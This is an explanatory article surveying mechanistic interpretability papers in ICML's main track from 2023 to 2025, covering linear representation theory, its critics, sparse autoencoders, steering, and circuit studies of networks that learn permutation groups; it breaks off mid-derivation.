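# Mechanistic interpretability papers in the ICML main track, 2023 to 2025

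## What the papers study and how they reached the conference

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying the numbers inside it. These are its weights, which it learns in training, and its activations, which it produces while processing an input. Developers choose how a network learns but not what it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a resulting gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. Most current work concerns large language models. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a large yearly research meeting, published papers on the subject in its 2023 to 2025 proceedings, ranging from mathematical theory to benchmarks.

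Researchers can also explain a model without examining its internals, by scoring its answers to thousands of questions or by changing part of an input and seeing how the output changes. LIME, an older explanation method, makes many small changes to one input, records the new predictions and fits a simple linear model to them. The coefficients show which parts of the input mattered for that decision. Saliency maps similarly highlight the influential regions of an image. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, object that these methods reveal how sensitive the output is to the input but leave out the computation in between. Two networks could use different procedures and agree on every test input, then disagree on an untested one.

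*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that Chris Olah, then a researcher working on image classifiers, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the analysis of a network's inner parts from saliency methods, which faced growing skepticism. The term first appeared publicly in 2020, in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers. Such analysis is usually compared to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

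### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. When a user types "The bar closes at" for the model to continue, a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this example, each word is one token. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of a few thousand numbers in a mid-sized model. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position.

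Every layer reads the residual stream and adds something to it. In the notation of *CircuitSteer* (2026), a paper on steering,

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l),$$

where $h_l$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$ and $F_l$ stands for that layer's attention and MLP parts. Since layers add and do not overwrite, the final vector is the sum of the embedding and every layer's contribution, and a researcher can examine those contributions one at a time. An activation is the vector at any chosen point along the way, such as the stream at "bar" after layer 10.

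Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head determines which positions to copy from and what to copy. In "The bar closes at 4", a head at "closes" can bring in information from "bar". In models that generate text, a rule called the causal mask lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates the effect by comparing that sentence with "The bar is made of metal". At "bar", the model's activations can't encode whether the word means a pub or a metal rod, because the words that settle this come later. Anyone searching for a concept inside a model therefore has to choose the right position as well as the right layer.

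MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work on each position separately. They transform what attention has gathered there, and might combine "bar" and "closes" into something closer to "a pub's opening hours". After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position, "at", to compute a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A logit is a score for how well that token would continue the text. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, write the resulting probabilities as

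$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big),$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the final vector for the context $x$, $\gamma(y)$ is a vector that the model stores for the candidate token $y$, and the product between them is the logit. A competent model should score "midnight" well above "metal". It then adds one token to the text and repeats the process.

### Directions, probes, interventions and circuits

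A direction is a line in activation space along which a concept may grow stronger or weaker. In an example from Park and colleagues, subtracting the stored vector for "king" from the one for "queen" gives an approximate male-to-female direction, and subtracting "king" from the French "roi" gives an English-to-French one. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent high-level concepts as directions.

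A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations. To build a probe for the concept of sport, a researcher could collect activations from a thousand sentences, half of them about sport, and fit a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that $w^\top h + b$ is positive for activations $h$ from the sport sentences and negative for the rest. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Probes can also mislead when experiments are badly designed. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that, in such experiments, many probing methods seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones. This is one reason later papers emphasize baselines so much.

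Steering changes the model's activations while it runs. The simplest version adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the residual stream,

$$h_l' = h_l + \alpha v,$$

and leaves the weights alone. If $v$ is a direction for baseball, the instruction "Write a poem" should now yield a poem about baseball. The strength $\alpha$ matters a good deal, since a small value may do nothing and a large one can garble the text.

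In an ablation, a researcher removes one attention head's contribution by setting its output to zero, then reruns the model to see which abilities it has lost. If the model can no longer repeat a name from earlier in a text, the head contributed to that ability. Other heads can sometimes compensate for the missing one, so an ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the head was unused.

A circuit is a group of parts of a model that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. In Sawant and Krejčí's example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. A head in an earlier layer records, at each position, which token came just before. A head in a later layer attends to the position that follows the first "Aunt" and copies "Sally" forward, which raises its logit.

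Researchers disagree about how much a circuit must explain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, includes the phrase "under specified interventions" in its definition, so a claim about a circuit holds only relative to the particular changes researchers make to the network. Some researchers also require a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that induction heads are only part of an explanation by that standard, because researchers would still have to show how the model recognizes the repetition and turns the copied information into a prediction.

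### Sparse autoencoders

It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one concept, but many respond to several unrelated ones. A common explanation is superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to pull these directions apart. It takes an activation $x$ from the language model and rewrites it as a combination of a few items, or latents, from a large dictionary. It has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

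$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $z$ holds one number per latent and is much longer than $x$. The function $\sigma$ sets many of these numbers to zero. ReLU, the common choice, sets every negative value to zero, while a variant, JumpReLU, does so for every value below a threshold that the SAE learns for each latent. The decoder then multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original activation.

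Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimize a loss with two terms. Jørgensen and Hansen give it as

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second is the number of nonzero latents multiplied by a penalty $\lambda$. Many SAEs instead penalize the sum of the latents' values, which is easier to optimize. The two terms conflict because more active latents allow a closer reconstruction but increase the second term. A higher $\lambda$ gives a shorter description that people can read more easily. For the last token of "We met at the bar", a good SAE might use one latent for drinking places, another for meetings and a few others, leaving thousands at zero.

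An SAE is trained without concept labels, so a person or a language model usually describes each latent afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is active. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore treat an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown. They also caution that its dictionary may not include all of the model's concepts.

Researchers can also use an SAE to steer a model. They fix one latent at a chosen value, run the decoder and pass the edited activation on to the rest of the model. Because $\hat{x}$ only approximates $x$, they also add back the original error, $x - \hat{x}$, to keep what the SAE failed to capture. AxBench, a steering benchmark from 2025, tests whether this works better than simpler methods.

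### The main track and the workshops

Papers in ICML's main track have passed double-blind peer review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. ICML's 2025 rules required authors to support every claim with reproducible experiments, sound theoretical analysis or both. Reviewers do not normally rerun the experiments. They judge the evidence and arguments as the paper presents them, and later researchers may still overturn its findings. Accepted papers appear in the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* (PMLR), volumes 202 (2023), 235 (2024) and 267 (2025).

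ICML's fact sheet for 2024 lists over 2,600 accepted main-track papers, an acceptance rate of 27.5% and 7,474 reviewers. The 2025 sheet lists 3,260 papers, a rate of 27% and 10,943 reviewers. Neither sheet gives the number of submissions. According to the 2026 sheet, ICML accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions, about twice as many papers as in 2025. Position papers, which argue for a point of view, have had their own track since 2024.

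ICML workshops are one-day events. ICML describes them as an informal forum for emerging questions and asks organizers to focus more on new ideas and open problems than the main conference does. Workshops may still have reviewers. ICML's 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability ran its own double-blind review and accepted 93 papers, with limits of four pages for short papers and eight for long ones. The workshop was non-archival, so acceptance did not lead to publication in the proceedings.

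This arrangement lets the same research appear twice. ICML bars papers already published in a conference or journal, but its rules for 2023, 2024 and 2025 all allow work from workshops without published proceedings. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues, for example, studied how small networks learn group operations from abstract algebra. They presented the work at a workshop of another conference, ICLR 2023, as *Neural Networks Learn Representation Theory*, and then in ICML's main track as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). The workshop abstract opens with the algorithm they found in the networks, while the ICML abstract opens with the broader question of whether different networks learn similar circuits for similar tasks. Both versions report mixed evidence on that question. The workshop took place in May, before ICML met but after its January 26 submission deadline.

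*The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, by Park, Choe and Veitch, changed more before reaching the main track. They presented the first version in a talk at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on causal representation learning. It defined linear representation through pairs of texts that differ in one concept, and connected the definition to probing and steering. The main-track version, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024), keeps that program and also addresses how to measure angles and lengths in a model's representation space. ICML hosted this paper in Vienna, and in the same week a follow-up by an enlarged team won first prize at the mechanistic interpretability workshop there.

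An organizer of the ICML 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability called it the first academic workshop on the subject and a lagging indicator of the field's growing legitimacy (*mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024*). The workshop moved to NeurIPS in 2025 and drew over 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third edition, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. ICML (2026) included that edition in its program for Seoul.

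No official list identifies the main-track papers that belong to the field. ICML's calls for papers did not list interpretability as an example topic in 2023 or 2024. The 2025 call listed it under "Trustworthy Machine Learning" but had no separate entry for mechanistic interpretability. Authors decide whether to call their work mechanistic interpretability, and they use the term inconsistently. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings, from a strict one that requires evidence about causes to a loose one that covers all research on interpreting AI. Another depends on the authors' community, regardless of their methods. *A Toy Model of Universality* uses the term in the first sentence of its abstract, but the abstract of Park and colleagues' ICML paper does not use it.

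Counts of the literature have the same problem. *Position* (2026), a critique of explainability research, used a language model to classify papers from ICML and other conferences by whether they claim to be primarily about mechanistic interpretability. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on the topic in 2025, 3.7 times the previous year's number, but that figure covers three venues, not ICML alone.

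The following sections cover a selection of main-track papers from this loosely defined group. They include Park and colleagues' theory of linear representation, two studies that trace mechanisms inside networks (one on group operations and one on toxic language), and tests such as AxBench that compare SAEs with simpler methods.

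## Theory: what it means for a concept to be a direction

Researchers have used the phrase "linear representation" for at least three different findings. One is that the vectors for "king" and "queen" differ in the same way as those for "man" and "woman". Another is that a linear probe can predict from a model's activations whether the next word will be French. A third is that adding a vector to the activations can turn English output into French. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, the ICML 2024 paper by Park, Choe and Veitch, defines each one exactly and proves when a direction found in one way also works for the others.

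### Word pairs, probes and steering vectors

The theory covers only the last step of a language model, where the probability of each possible next word $y$ is proportional to $\exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big)$. Here $\lambda(x)$ is the final context vector and $\gamma(y)$ is the stored word vector. But much probing and steering research works on earlier layers, and Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the theorems can't justify claims about those layers. They add that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of a network, and that nobody has yet explained why.

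Park, Choe and Veitch treat a concept as anything about the output that can change while the rest stays the same. They consider only concepts with two values, and specify each concept by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For male⇒female, the pairs include ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen"). Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Male⇒female and English⇒French are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, since a word can't switch to French and to Russian at once.

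A concept $W$ has a word-space direction $\bar\gamma_W$ if, for every counterfactual pair, subtracting the first word's vector from the second's gives a positive multiple of $\bar\gamma_W$. This is the first meaning of "linear", and the link to probing takes one line. Suppose the next word must be either "king" or "queen". Dividing one probability by the other cancels the constant of proportionality, so

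$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x)^\top \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\, \lambda(x)^\top \bar\gamma_W .$$

The log-odds are linear in the context vector, as a linear probe assumes, and $\bar\gamma_W$ supplies the probe's weights. The positive number $\alpha$ may differ between pairs, but the direction is the same. A probe trained on ordinary text can pick up accidental correlations, which a direction built from word pairs avoids. If French texts were mostly about men, for example, a probe for French might partly detect whether a text is about men.

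Steering needs a direction among the context vectors. Consider "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The second raises the probability of female words and should leave separable concepts such as language alone. If the differences between all such pairs of contexts are positive multiples of one vector $\bar\lambda_W$, that vector is the concept's context-space direction. Applying the log-odds formula to both contexts then gives

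$$\bar\lambda_W^\top \bar\gamma_W > 0, \qquad \bar\lambda_W^\top \bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

for every concept $Z$ that is causally separable from $W$. The steering theorem follows. Adding $c\,\bar\lambda_W$ to the context vector raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" in proportion to $c$. It changes the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by a multiple of $\bar\lambda_W^\top \bar\gamma_Z$, which is zero.

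### Which angles mean anything

Word pairs are easy to collect, but pairs of contexts that differ in exactly one concept are not. It would help to compute $\bar\lambda_W$ from $\bar\gamma_W$. Doing so requires an inner product, a rule that multiplies two vectors into a number and so determines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is the obvious candidate, but nothing in a model's training singles it out. Take any invertible matrix $A$ and any fixed vector $\beta$, and replace the model's vectors by

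$$g(y) = A\gamma(y) + \beta, \qquad \ell(x) = A^{-\top}\lambda(x).$$

The new score $\ell(x)^\top g(y)$ equals the old one plus a term that is the same for every word, which cancels when the model turns scores into probabilities. The predictions therefore stay the same, but the angles between word vectors can change completely. A cosine of 0.6 between two concepts may reflect only the coordinates that training happened to produce.

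Park, Choe and Veitch propose instead that causally separable concepts should be perpendicular. They call any such inner product a causal inner product and write it as $\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top M v$. Under a causal inner product, the vector $M\bar\gamma_W$ meets both conditions given above for the context-space direction. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, only one direction meets both conditions, so $M\bar\gamma_W$ must equal $\bar\lambda_W$ up to scale. Word pairs therefore give both the probe and the steering vector, which unites the three meanings.

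Finding $M$ takes one more assumption. Pick a word uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Learning that it is French should reveal almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. In symbols, $\bar\lambda_W^\top\gamma$ and $\bar\lambda_Z^\top\gamma$ are uncorrelated for separable $W$ and $Z$. Now let the columns of $G$ be the word-space directions of $d$ mutually separable concepts, where $d$ is the dimension of the space, each scaled to length 1 under $M$. Because they are perpendicular, $G^\top M G = I$, so $M^{-1} = GG^\top$. The lack of correlation makes $G^\top M\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,M G$ a diagonal matrix, which the paper writes as $D^{-1}$. Combining the two gives

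$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma) = G D^{-1} G^\top .$$

The matrix $D$ remains free, and the paper offers no principle for choosing it. Setting $D = I$ gives $M = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ and hence

$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} v .$$

These are demanding premises. In LLaMA-2 they call for 4,096 mutually separable concepts, each with an exact direction, while the experiments examine 27.

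For example, suppose two-dimensional word vectors have covariance $\mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, so they spread more along the first axis, and two concepts have directions $u = (2, 1)$ and $v = (2, -1)$. Their dot product is $4 - 1 = 3$ and each has length $\sqrt5$, so their ordinary cosine is $3/5 = 0.6$. The causal inner product divides the first coordinate's contribution by 4, giving $4/4 - 1 = 0$, so the concepts are orthogonal under it.

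The choice of vector matters for steering. If a researcher adds $u$ to a context vector, the score difference rises by 5 for a word pair separated by $u$, but also by 3 for a pair separated by $v$. Adding the vector from the theorem, $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}u = (0.5, 1)$, raises the first score difference by 2 and leaves the second unchanged.

### Experiments on LLaMA-2

Park, Choe and Veitch tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. Of their 27 concepts, 22 follow the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), a collection of word analogies. Four are pairs of languages, and the last contrasts common words with rarer synonyms. The word pairs came from BATS for 18 concepts, from ChatGPT-4 for eight and from an existing list of capitals for one. Each word had to be a single token, which ruled out words such as "princess". The number of pairs per concept ranged from 4 for pronoun⇒possessive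 to 63 for noun⇒plural.

They first checked whether the pairs share a direction. For each pair, they averaged the differences of all the other pairs and projected the omitted pair's difference onto that average. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the omitted pairs aligned with the average much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, which has pairs such as "bus" and "seats".

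Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, with larger values among the verb forms and among the languages. The ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2, which surprised the authors, though it did worse for some, such as frequent⇒infrequent. In Google's Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product failed to reflect meaning, while the causal inner product still worked. *When Language Representations Interact*, an ICML 2026 paper, applied the same kind of product to 28 contrasts between languages in three models and found the language concepts largely separable.

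In the probing test, the French⇒Spanish direction separated random passages of French Wikipedia from Spanish ones, although it came from word pairs alone. The male⇒female direction did not separate the French passages from the Spanish ones.

The steering experiment used 15 contexts that LLaMA-2 would continue with "king", such as "Long live the". Adding the male⇒female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and left those of "King" over "king" almost unchanged. When the vector was strong enough, "queen" became the most likely next word after "Long live the". After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word was "woman", followed by "queen". The 15 contexts are not independent tests of the log-odds, because a given steering vector at the last layer changes the log-odds of two words by the same amount in every context.

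Log-odds within a pair also leave out the rest of the vocabulary. The odds of "King" over "king" can stay fixed while both words lose probability to unrelated words. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) raise this point in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* against the earlier tests, whose three authors also worked on the new paper. They propose "dual steering", which replaces the covariance over the whole vocabulary with one that weights each word by its current probability, and recomputes it at every small step. In their tests on Gemma-3-4B and an image-text model, this changed unrelated outputs less than adding the probe's vector did.

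### The objection from high-dimensional space

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the orthogonality is close to inevitable. Their criticism covers both the ICML paper and its follow-up on categories. Using the inverse covariance amounts to whitening the word vectors, which means rescaling them so that they spread equally in all directions. In $n$ dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$. For LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.016, so two directions with no meaning would look orthogonal.

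They reran the follow-up's code on lists of emotion words, on nonsense categories that mixed items such as "toaster" and "penguin", and on a random matrix in place of Gemma's trained word vectors. Each run produced similar pictures. They were especially troubled that joy looked orthogonal to sadness, because they expected opposites to point in opposite directions.

This objection doesn't invalidate the theorems. Each is a conditional whose premise is that such directions and such an inner product exist, and the deduction holds even if random vectors also happen to be orthogonal. But the objection weakens the evidence that the premises hold in real models. Near-zero values between separable concepts are weak evidence, because unrelated random directions would produce them too. The failure of the ordinary dot product in Gemma isn't decisive either, because whitening would tend to remove large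 cosines whether or not they were related to meaning.

In the steering test, the stability of "King" against "king" measures the same near-orthogonality again, but the rise of "queen" is separate evidence. The alignment of omitted word pairs is also separate evidence, since chance in high dimensions predicts no alignment and the random pairs showed little. So is the separation of French from Spanish text. The larger values among related concepts are harder to interpret, because verb⇒Ving and verb⇒Ved both subtract the vectors of base verbs, and two differences that share a word will have a positive inner product even if all the vectors are random.

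*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also criticizes the definitions. Concepts such as truthfulness have no obvious single-word pairs, and "king" and "queen" differ in more than sex. They also start with different letters and name adjacent cards in a deck. Averaging over pairs such as "actor" and "actress" reduces the effect of these other differences, but it doesn't help with concepts that have no obvious pairs.

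### Categories and hierarchies

In a follow-up at ICLR 2025, Park and colleagues study concepts without natural opposites, such as "is an animal", which has no counterfactual pair like "king" and "queen". They define its vector $\bar\ell_{\text{animal}}$ in the whitened space as one that raises the probability of animal words without changing the odds between any two of them. "Dog" and "cat" must then have the same inner product with the vector, and they show that with a suitable choice of origin, all non-animal words have inner product zero. This gives the concept a length as well as a direction. A category such as {mammal, bird, fish} is represented by a polytope whose corners are the vectors of its members.

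Moving toward "animal" shouldn't change the odds of a mammal against a bird either. From this the authors prove that

$$\bar\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp \bar\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \bar\ell_{\text{animal}} .$$

In other words, the vector for "mammal" is the one for "animal" plus a perpendicular remainder.

They tested this on 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, using Gemma-2B and, for the nouns, LLaMA-3-8B. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. The vectors of the other 30% projected onto it about as predicted, and this pattern vanished when they shuffled the word vectors among the words. In a steering test, adding the plant⇒animal direction raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by an average of only −0.06. That second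 change had a standard deviation of 1.22, though, so the odds for many individual pairs shifted by a factor of three or more.

The objection is strong against the first version of this work. Suppose six words have perpendicular vectors of equal length, and someone invents a category "blegg" for the first three and a subcategory "lant" for the first alone. If each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors, then "blegg" is perpendicular to "lant" minus "blegg", although neither category means anything. Golechha and colleagues use the sum instead of the average, and this relation fails with the sum, but the average fits the follow-up's definition and their point holds with it. Polytopes are no better as evidence, since almost any small set of vectors in a large space forms one. A commenter on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of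 the criticism, drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and also got polytopes, though their corners lay closer to the center than those of the animal categories.

Park replied in the comments, agreeing that the original experiments "lacked sufficient baselines" and pointing to new controls. Park also objected that the critics' plot did not use an estimated vector for joy. With their own word lists, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.2246, about ten times the typical size for random vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. A positive value fits the extended theory, in which two emotions share a component for emotion in general. The authors also argued by email that some contexts make both "joy" and "sad" more likely, so the two need not be opposites. The critics were still concerned about what this means for steering.

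One new control replaced each category's parent with a random category $r$. The cosine between $\bar\ell_{\text{child}} - \bar\ell_r$ and $\bar\ell_r$ was far from zero, which Park and colleagues took as evidence that the near-orthogonality they found with true parents wasn't an accident of high dimensionality. Lee and colleagues find this contrast largely trivial, and the arithmetic supports them. If $\bar\ell_{\text{child}}$ and $\bar\ell_r$ are unrelated, their inner product is near zero, so the inner product of $\bar\ell_{\text{child}} - \bar\ell_r$ with $\bar\ell_r$ is about $-\lVert\bar\ell_r\rVert^2$, which can't be zero. If $\bar\ell_{\text{child}}$ and $\bar\ell_r$ also have equal length, the cosine is about −0.71.

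A second control is more convincing. Orthogonality remained even after the word vectors were shuffled because, as in the "blegg" example, every word in the child category is also in the parent. The control then used a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so that some of the child's words no longer counted toward the parent. The real vectors stayed orthogonal, but the shuffled ones did not, with cosines of around −0.2. Vectors for mammals must therefore share something with those of animals outside the sample, which vectors for invented categories would not. This answers the claim that the hierarchical result is trivial, at least for the categories tested, but it doesn't make the near-zero values in the ICML paper better evidence.

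Orthogonality may still not be the best explanation of the pattern. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a hierarchical geometry from how often words appear near one another, and finds it both in word2vec, an older word-embedding method, and in large language models. On this account, the hierarchy is real but doesn't require concept directions to be exactly perpendicular. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies the middle layers and names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" under the concept "baseball player". The follow-up's method can't handle either.

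## Experiments that trace a mechanism inside a network

Researchers can start from a trained network and work backwards to the steps of its computation, whereas work on the theory of linear representation starts from definitions and tests whether models satisfy them. An explanation found by working backwards can fit most of the researchers' measurements and still be incomplete. This happened with two explanations published at ICML, one of how networks combine permutations and one of how they suppress toxic language.

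### From clock arithmetic to permutations

On a 12-hour clock, 5 + 9 = 2. One way to compute this is to treat each number as a rotation of the hour hand, since turning it by 5/12 of a circle and then by 9/12 leaves it at 2. A network could store each rotation as a 2×2 matrix and multiply the matrices for the inputs $a$ and $b$. To score a candidate answer $c$, it would undo the rotation for $c$ and take the trace of the result, which is the sum of the diagonal entries:

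$$2\cos\big(2\pi(a+b-c)/12\big).$$

For 5 and 9, the score peaks at 2 when $c = 2$. It is about 1.73 for the neighbors $c = 1$ and $c = 3$, and −2 for $c = 8$. A second set of rotations, in which each number stands for a turn five times as large, makes the peak stand out more. The scores from the two sets add up to 4 at $c = 2$ and to at most 2 anywhere else.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended this idea to any finite group. A group is a set of elements, such as the hours on a clock, with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. Their main example was $S_5$, the 120 permutations (rearrangements) of five items. Order matters when combining these permutations, so swapping the items in places 1 and 2 and then those in places 2 and 3 gives a different result from making the swaps in reverse order.

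A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to every element $g$ so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. A representation is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones. $S_5$ has a one-dimensional "sign" representation, which is +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. The matrices of its four-dimensional "standard" representation rearrange five evenly spaced points on a sphere.

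Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to predict the product $ab$ of two group elements $a$ and $b$. Their main network had separate embeddings for the two inputs, one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and a logit for each of the 120 possible answers. They proposed that the embeddings store the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, where $\rho$ is a representation of the group, that the hidden layer multiplies them, and that the last layer computes the trace of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$ for each possible answer $c$.

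Over all inputs and answers, the logits correlated at 0.509 with the scores from the sign representation and at 0.767 with those from the standard representation. The two sets of scores are orthogonal, so their squared correlations add, and together they explain 84.8% of the logits' variance. Keeping only this part of the logits cut the test loss by 70%. Removing the standard representation's $\rho(ab)$ from the hidden layer raised the loss from $2.38 \times 10^{-6}$ to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

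The evidence for the multiplication step was weaker. The product $\rho(ab)$ accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons associated with the standard representation, and the inputs $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ accounted for most of the rest. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how ReLUs could multiply in one dimension, but not how they would multiply 4×4 matrices.

They used this account to test universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn similar features and circuits for similar tasks. Weak universality requires only that networks share general principles, while strong universality requires the same specific features and circuits. They examined two architectures on seven groups with four random seeds each, and trained another 50 networks on $S_5$. All the networks they analyzed fitted the proposed algorithm, which supports the weak form. But which representations the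 networks learned, how many, and in what order varied between seeds, which counts against the strong form. They were puzzled that networks learned the standard representation more often than its product with the sign representation, although both have four dimensions.

### Neurons that detect cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup for $S_5$ and for $S_6$, the permutations of six items. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the one-dimensional case. Their explanation uses subgroups (smaller groups inside a group) and cosets (the equal-sized blocks obtained by combining a subgroup with each element of the group). For example, the even permutations form a subgroup of $S_5$, and its two cosets are the even and odd permutations.

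The simplest example is a neuron that helps determine whether the product of its two inputs is even or odd. It adds a number from each input and applies ReLU. The first input contributes +1 if it is even and −1 if it is odd, and the second contributes the reverse.

| First input | Second input | Sum | After ReLU | Product |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Even | Even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | Odd |
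| Odd | Even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |

The product is always odd when the neuron outputs 2, but one of the three cases that produce an output of 0 is also odd. A second neuron with all its signs reversed outputs 2 in that case. The two outputs therefore sum to 2 for every odd product and 0 for every even one, so the last layer can use them to favor answers with the right parity.

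Other neurons indicate whether a fact such as "the product moves item 1 to place 5" is true. It is true if one permutation moves item 1 to some place $k$ and the other moves whatever is in place $k$ to place 5. The neuron's first number depends only on where item 1 goes, and is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The second depends only on which place's item moves to place 5, and for the same $k$ it is the negative of the first. The sum is therefore zero exactly when the two places match. There are 25 such facts about five items, and together they identify the permutation.

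Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$. For each neuron, they searched all the subgroups for one whose cosets reduced the variation in the neuron's inputs. They found one for more than 99.2% of neurons, and in the vast majority the inputs were almost exactly constant within each coset. The matrix account does not predict this. They then made changes to the $S_5$ networks that, under their own account, should have either a large effect or none. The table gives averages over the 128 networks.

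| Change | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 99.99% | $1.97 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Flip the sign of the left input's values | 0% | 22.39 |
| Flip the sign of the right input's values | 0% | 22.36 |
| Flip both signs | 100% | $1.97 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | $3.69 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 |
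| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 |

Flipping one sign destroys the cancellation. In the even/odd neuron, the sum is then nonzero for even products and zero for odd ones, so the network favors the wrong answers. This may be why accuracy fell to 0% rather than the 0.8% expected from guessing. Flipping both signs preserves every zero. The absolute value helps because it keeps the negative sums that ReLU would set to zero, so one neuron can replace two. Noise with a positive mean does more damage because it pushes sums that should be zero above ReLU's threshold.

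Most of the earlier evidence fits this account too. The trace of a standard-representation matrix equals the number of items that the permutation leaves in place, minus one. The score for a candidate $c$ is therefore the number of items that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place, minus one. A network that only counts shared cosets would produce the same logits as one that multiplies matrices, so the 84.8% figure fits both explanations.

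### A proof that combines the two accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found a structure that both papers had missed. The networks use a small set $B$ of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange among themselves. For the standard representation, these can be the five evenly spaced points on the sphere. Each pair of vectors $u$ and $v$ from the set has its own neuron, or several that act as one, and together they compute

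$$f(c \mid a,b) = -\sum_{u,v \in B} u^\top \rho(c)\,v \;\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[u^\top \rho(a)\,p - p^\top \rho(b)\,v\big],$$

where $p$ is a fixed vector shared by all the neurons. The values inside the ReLU are combinations of the entries of $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, as the matrix account requires. They are also constant on cosets, because many permutations send $u$ to the same point.

The formula shows how the network can find the product without a separate multiplication step. Since $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ only rearrange the set, relabeling its vectors leaves the sum unchanged and turns it into

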